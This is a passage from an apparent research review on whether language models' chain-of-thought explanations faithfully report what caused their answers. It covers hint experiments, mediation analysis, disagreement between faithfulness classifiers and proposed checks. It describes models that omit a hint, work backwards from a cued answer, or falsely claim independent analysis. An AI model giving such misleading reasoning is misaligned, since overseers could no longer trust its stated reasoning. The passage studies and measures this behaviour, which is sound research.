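Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint suggesting an answer to the prompt and looked at cases where the model adopted that answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models are well over a year old, so these rates are weak evidence about the best current ones.

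Researchers can sometimes observe a cue's effect inside the model. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes a case from Lindsey and colleagues in which the prompt contained a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, which led to 4. The researchers traced its internal computation and found that it had started from 4 and worked backwards to 0.8.

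FBBS could easily miss a cue like the professor's remark. If the remark makes OLMo choose the gyrfalcon after almost any sentence, the forward score will determine which explanation ranks first, and a fact about birds fills the blank more naturally than a fact about a professor. The search might still return the correct cause, "a professor thinks the answer is the gyrfalcon", but a filter against explanations that leak the answer would remove it.

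### Whether leaving out a hint is unfaithful

Researchers disagree about what these experiments show. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* argues that reasoning text cannot explain an answer without further verification. It strictly defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how these factors led to the answer. Under this definition, the answer must depend on the stated steps, no decisive factor may be missing, and the reasoning should be sound.

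The paper then argues that reasoning text often fails this standard, relying heavily on the hint experiments. It also cites cases where a model corrects an error without saying so. In one, the model calculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step. The paper attributes this to a language model doing many calculations in parallel, while a written argument can follow only one line at a time.

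A good deal of research depends on whether a model's reasoning text accurately describes its computation. For the paper, GPT-4o classified 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and labeled 217 of them as relying on reasoning text as an account of that computation, including 14 of the 35 papers on medicine.

Zaman and Srivastava replied to the paper's first version in December 2025. They assume that any explanation in words has to compress what the model did. They argue that a text that leaves out a hint may be incomplete but still faithful, because what it does say may reflect the model's reasoning. They found that chains of thought from three small models omitted the hint in at least 80 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer. They then ran other tests on the chains that had left it out.

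Replacing such a chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in up to 60 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B. That model's chains also did well on the unlearning test, but this result now looks weak because Mitsuhashi and colleagues later found, in control experiments, that unlearning irrelevant sentences also changed many answers.

Their strongest evidence comes from *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. A hint can raise the probability of an answer directly, or it can change the reasoning text, which then raises the probability. Let $x$ be the question and $c$ the reasoning the model writes for it, let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the versions with the hint, and let $p_h$ be the probability of the hinted answer. The average effects are:

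$$\text{direct} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\right], \qquad \text{indirect} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers remove the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this effect was reliably different from zero for all three small models on all three question sets, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor. The hint therefore affected the answers partly through the reasoning.

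Despite this result, an explanation can be a poor guide to what caused the answer. Suppose a professor's remark leads a model to write that gyrfalcons match the sand, and that sentence then leads it to answer "gyrfalcon". The sentence does help cause the answer, but someone who read only the sentence would try to correct the model's view of falcons when they should have deleted the remark. Zaman and Srivastava are right that the rest of the text can affect the answer even when the explanation omits a hint. But to be useful for diagnosis, an explanation needs to mention a hint that changes the answer.

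The backward score in FBBS is very similar to $p_h(x, c_h)$, since both measure how likely an answer is after a particular text. But OLMo's sentence did not come before its answer, so the score can't show an indirect effect of this kind.

Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They sampled 128 chains per question. If $n$ of them reach the hinted answer and $m$ of those mention the hint, the probability that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen chains mentions it is

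$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \binom{n-m}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

When the hint was the professor's opinion, this rose to nearly 0.9 for Gemma 3 4B at $k$ = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the two Llama models. When the hint was hidden in metadata or in black squares beside an option, more samples hardly helped any of the three models.

The value at $k$ = 16 can be high even when single explanations rarely mention the hint. If 10 chains out of 100 mention it, faithful@1 is 0.10 but faithful@16 is 0.84. The language model that judged whether a chain mentioned the hint was also unreliable. Only 36 per cent of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31 per cent of the real ones. With sixteen samples, such a judge has sixteen chances to report a mention that isn't there, although this alone would not explain why the curve stayed flat for the other hints.

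### Different counts of the same traces

Even researchers who agree to count mentions of a hint can get very different totals. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 reasoning traces in which one of 12 open models had switched to a hinted wrong answer. He then classified every trace in three ways:

- A search for 38 patterns of words, such as "the professor suggested", rated 74.4 per cent of the traces faithful.
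- The same search, followed by a vote among three language models on the traces it had not matched, gave 82.6 per cent.
- Claude Sonnet 4, which had to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, gave 69.7 per cent.

The gap between the last two methods depended mostly on the type of hint:

| Hint | Search plus vote | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
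| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| Information the model should not have | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Grading code | 80.6% | 77.7% |

For opinions, the search and vote accepted 883 traces that Sonnet rejected, while Sonnet accepted only two that they rejected. In a typical disputed trace, the model writes that the professor suggested B, that it has analysed the chemistry carefully, and that it also arrives at B. The word search counts the trace as faithful because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet counts it as unfaithful because it claims independent analysis.

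Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's stricter one is closer to what faithfulness is supposed to mean. All of these traces come from cases where the model gave a different answer without the hint, so the claim that it reached B independently is probably false. Sonnet's reading could still be wrong in individual cases, since any added text can occasionally flip an answer, and there were no human labels to compare it with.

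The choice of classifier can also change which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under search and vote but seventh under Sonnet, while OLMo-3.1-32B, a much newer relative of OLMo-7B, moved from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 per cent under search and vote and 74.8 per cent under Sonnet, compared with the 39 per cent Chen and colleagues had reported with different prompts.

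Some of the disagreement may have simpler causes. According to Young's companion study, *Lie to Me* (2026), Sonnet read up to 8,000 characters of each trace, while the voting models read only 4,000. The figures for the word search are also inconsistent. Those for each type of hint average 81.9 per cent instead of 74.4, so at least one set seems to be wrong.

Automatic measures of faithfulness may be least reliable when the model's answer is wrong. These cases matter most for FBBS because a spurious belief always belongs to a wrong answer. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared four such measures with existing labels that mark traces as faithful or unfaithful. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing, the measures scored between 0.54 and 0.67 when the answer was right and between 0.49 and 0.55 when it was wrong. None could be distinguished from guessing on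 the wrong answers.

### Several explanations instead of one

One explanation may leave out the cause of an answer, so a natural response is to collect several. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis of July 2026, combines different forms of explanation rather than sampling the same form repeatedly. Sun studies highlights, which mark the input words that mattered most, as well as free-text explanations and chains of thought. She concludes that no single form or measure is enough for every task.

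Highlights and written explanations have different weaknesses. In one of her examples, a model checks a claim about someone called Rodney against a piece of evidence. A highlight can mark "Rodney", "California" and "USA" as important, but it can't show that the name in the claim matters because it matches the name in the evidence. A sentence can state that connection, but the model may not have used it to reach its answer. A highlight made by deleting words and measuring how the output changes is at least based on the model's behaviour.

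Highlights would therefore be a useful addition to FBBS. Someone could delete "in the Sahara" from the camouflage question and measure how far the probability of "gyrfalcon" falls. If it hardly changed, that would be evidence against the explanation about Saharan sand, because OLMo would be choosing the bird regardless of the desert. A sharp fall would show that the desert mattered, though perhaps only through an association between words.

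Taking several explanations from FBBS itself would help less. The lower-ranked ones come from the same prompt and the same search, so they are likely to omit the same things, as when sixteen explanations all give facts about falcons and none mentions option C.

### Sensitivity to the wording of the prompt

The wording of the fill-in prompt can also introduce error. Niwa and colleagues asked for a "concise fact", but they could have written "The reason is that" or "This follows because". If OLMo names the bird's range after one of these prompts and its plumage after another, at least one of those sentences appeared because of the prompt's wording.

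FBBS makes this fairly easy to measure because it involves no random sampling. Running the same prompt twice gives the same sentence, so any difference between prompts comes from the wording. Someone could write $K$ versions of the prompt, run the search with each, sort the resulting sentences by meaning, and calculate the share of pairs that agree:

$$A = \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} [\, b_i \text{ and } b_j \text{ state the same proposition} \,]$$

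The bracket is 1 if the two sentences agree and 0 if they don't. Suppose ten prompts return six sentences about the bird's range, three about its plumage and one about desert heat. Then 15 + 3 = 18 of the 45 pairs agree, so $A$ is 0.40. Given Young's results, at least two judges should sort the sentences, and the researchers should report how often the judges differ.

Scoring each of the ten sentences under all ten prompts would show whether a disagreement comes from the search or from the score. If the sentence about the range scores best under every prompt, the search failed to find it in four cases. If each prompt gives the best score to the sentence found with it, the score depends on the prompt's wording.

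A few prompts, such as "The model chose this option because", should allow for causes other than facts about animals. OLMo might complete this one with "it was the third in the list". That explanation would be no more trustworthy than the gyrfalcon sentence, since OLMo may be unable to report what influences its choices, but it would suggest another cause to test.

Low agreement is a good reason to discard a sentence, but high agreement is a weaker reason to keep one, because the question may suggest the same sentence under any prompt. If ten prompts ending in "koala" agree just as often on a sentence about dusty fur, agreement shows only that the question has one obvious kind of explanation.

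### Hypotheses and predictions

An unreliable explanation can still suggest what to test. If the judge's count is roughly right, someone who read sixteen of Gemma's explanations, written with the professor's opinion in the prompt, would have had a good chance of finding at least one that mentioned the professor. They could then delete the opinion and see whether the answer changed, which would settle whether the opinion had affected it even though most of the explanations left it out.

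*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* also accepts that imperfect reasoning text can be useful. It considers text that omits a shortcut incomplete but not false, and therefore useful once someone has validated it. It considers text actively misleading when it argues for an answer that a hidden cue produced.

Knowing a model's belief can also help to predict its answers to similar questions, as with the false baking temperature that Slocum and colleagues implanted in Llama. The gyrfalcon sentence should support such predictions if it names the real cause, and other causes predict different answers:

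| Change to the camouflage question | If OLMo used the belief | If it favours option C | If it links falcons with deserts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the koala and the gyrfalcon | Gyrfalcon | Koala | Gyrfalcon |
| Ask which animal has the worst camouflage | Another animal | Gyrfalcon | Gyrfalcon |
| Replace the Sahara with Greenland | Probably another animal | Gyrfalcon | Hard to say |

Asking for the worst camouflage is particularly useful because a model that believes gyrfalcons blend into the sand should stop choosing them, while one that only links two words may keep choosing them. FBBS would hide this difference. If OLMo still answered "gyrfalcon", the search would look for a fact that leads to that answer, perhaps that gyrfalcons have white feathers that stand out against the sand.

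These questions don't prove that the belief produced the original answer, since a model may misinterpret "worst" or have relevant information about Greenland. But asking them takes only three short queries, and they can expose many wrong explanations before anyone starts the thousands of unlearning runs.
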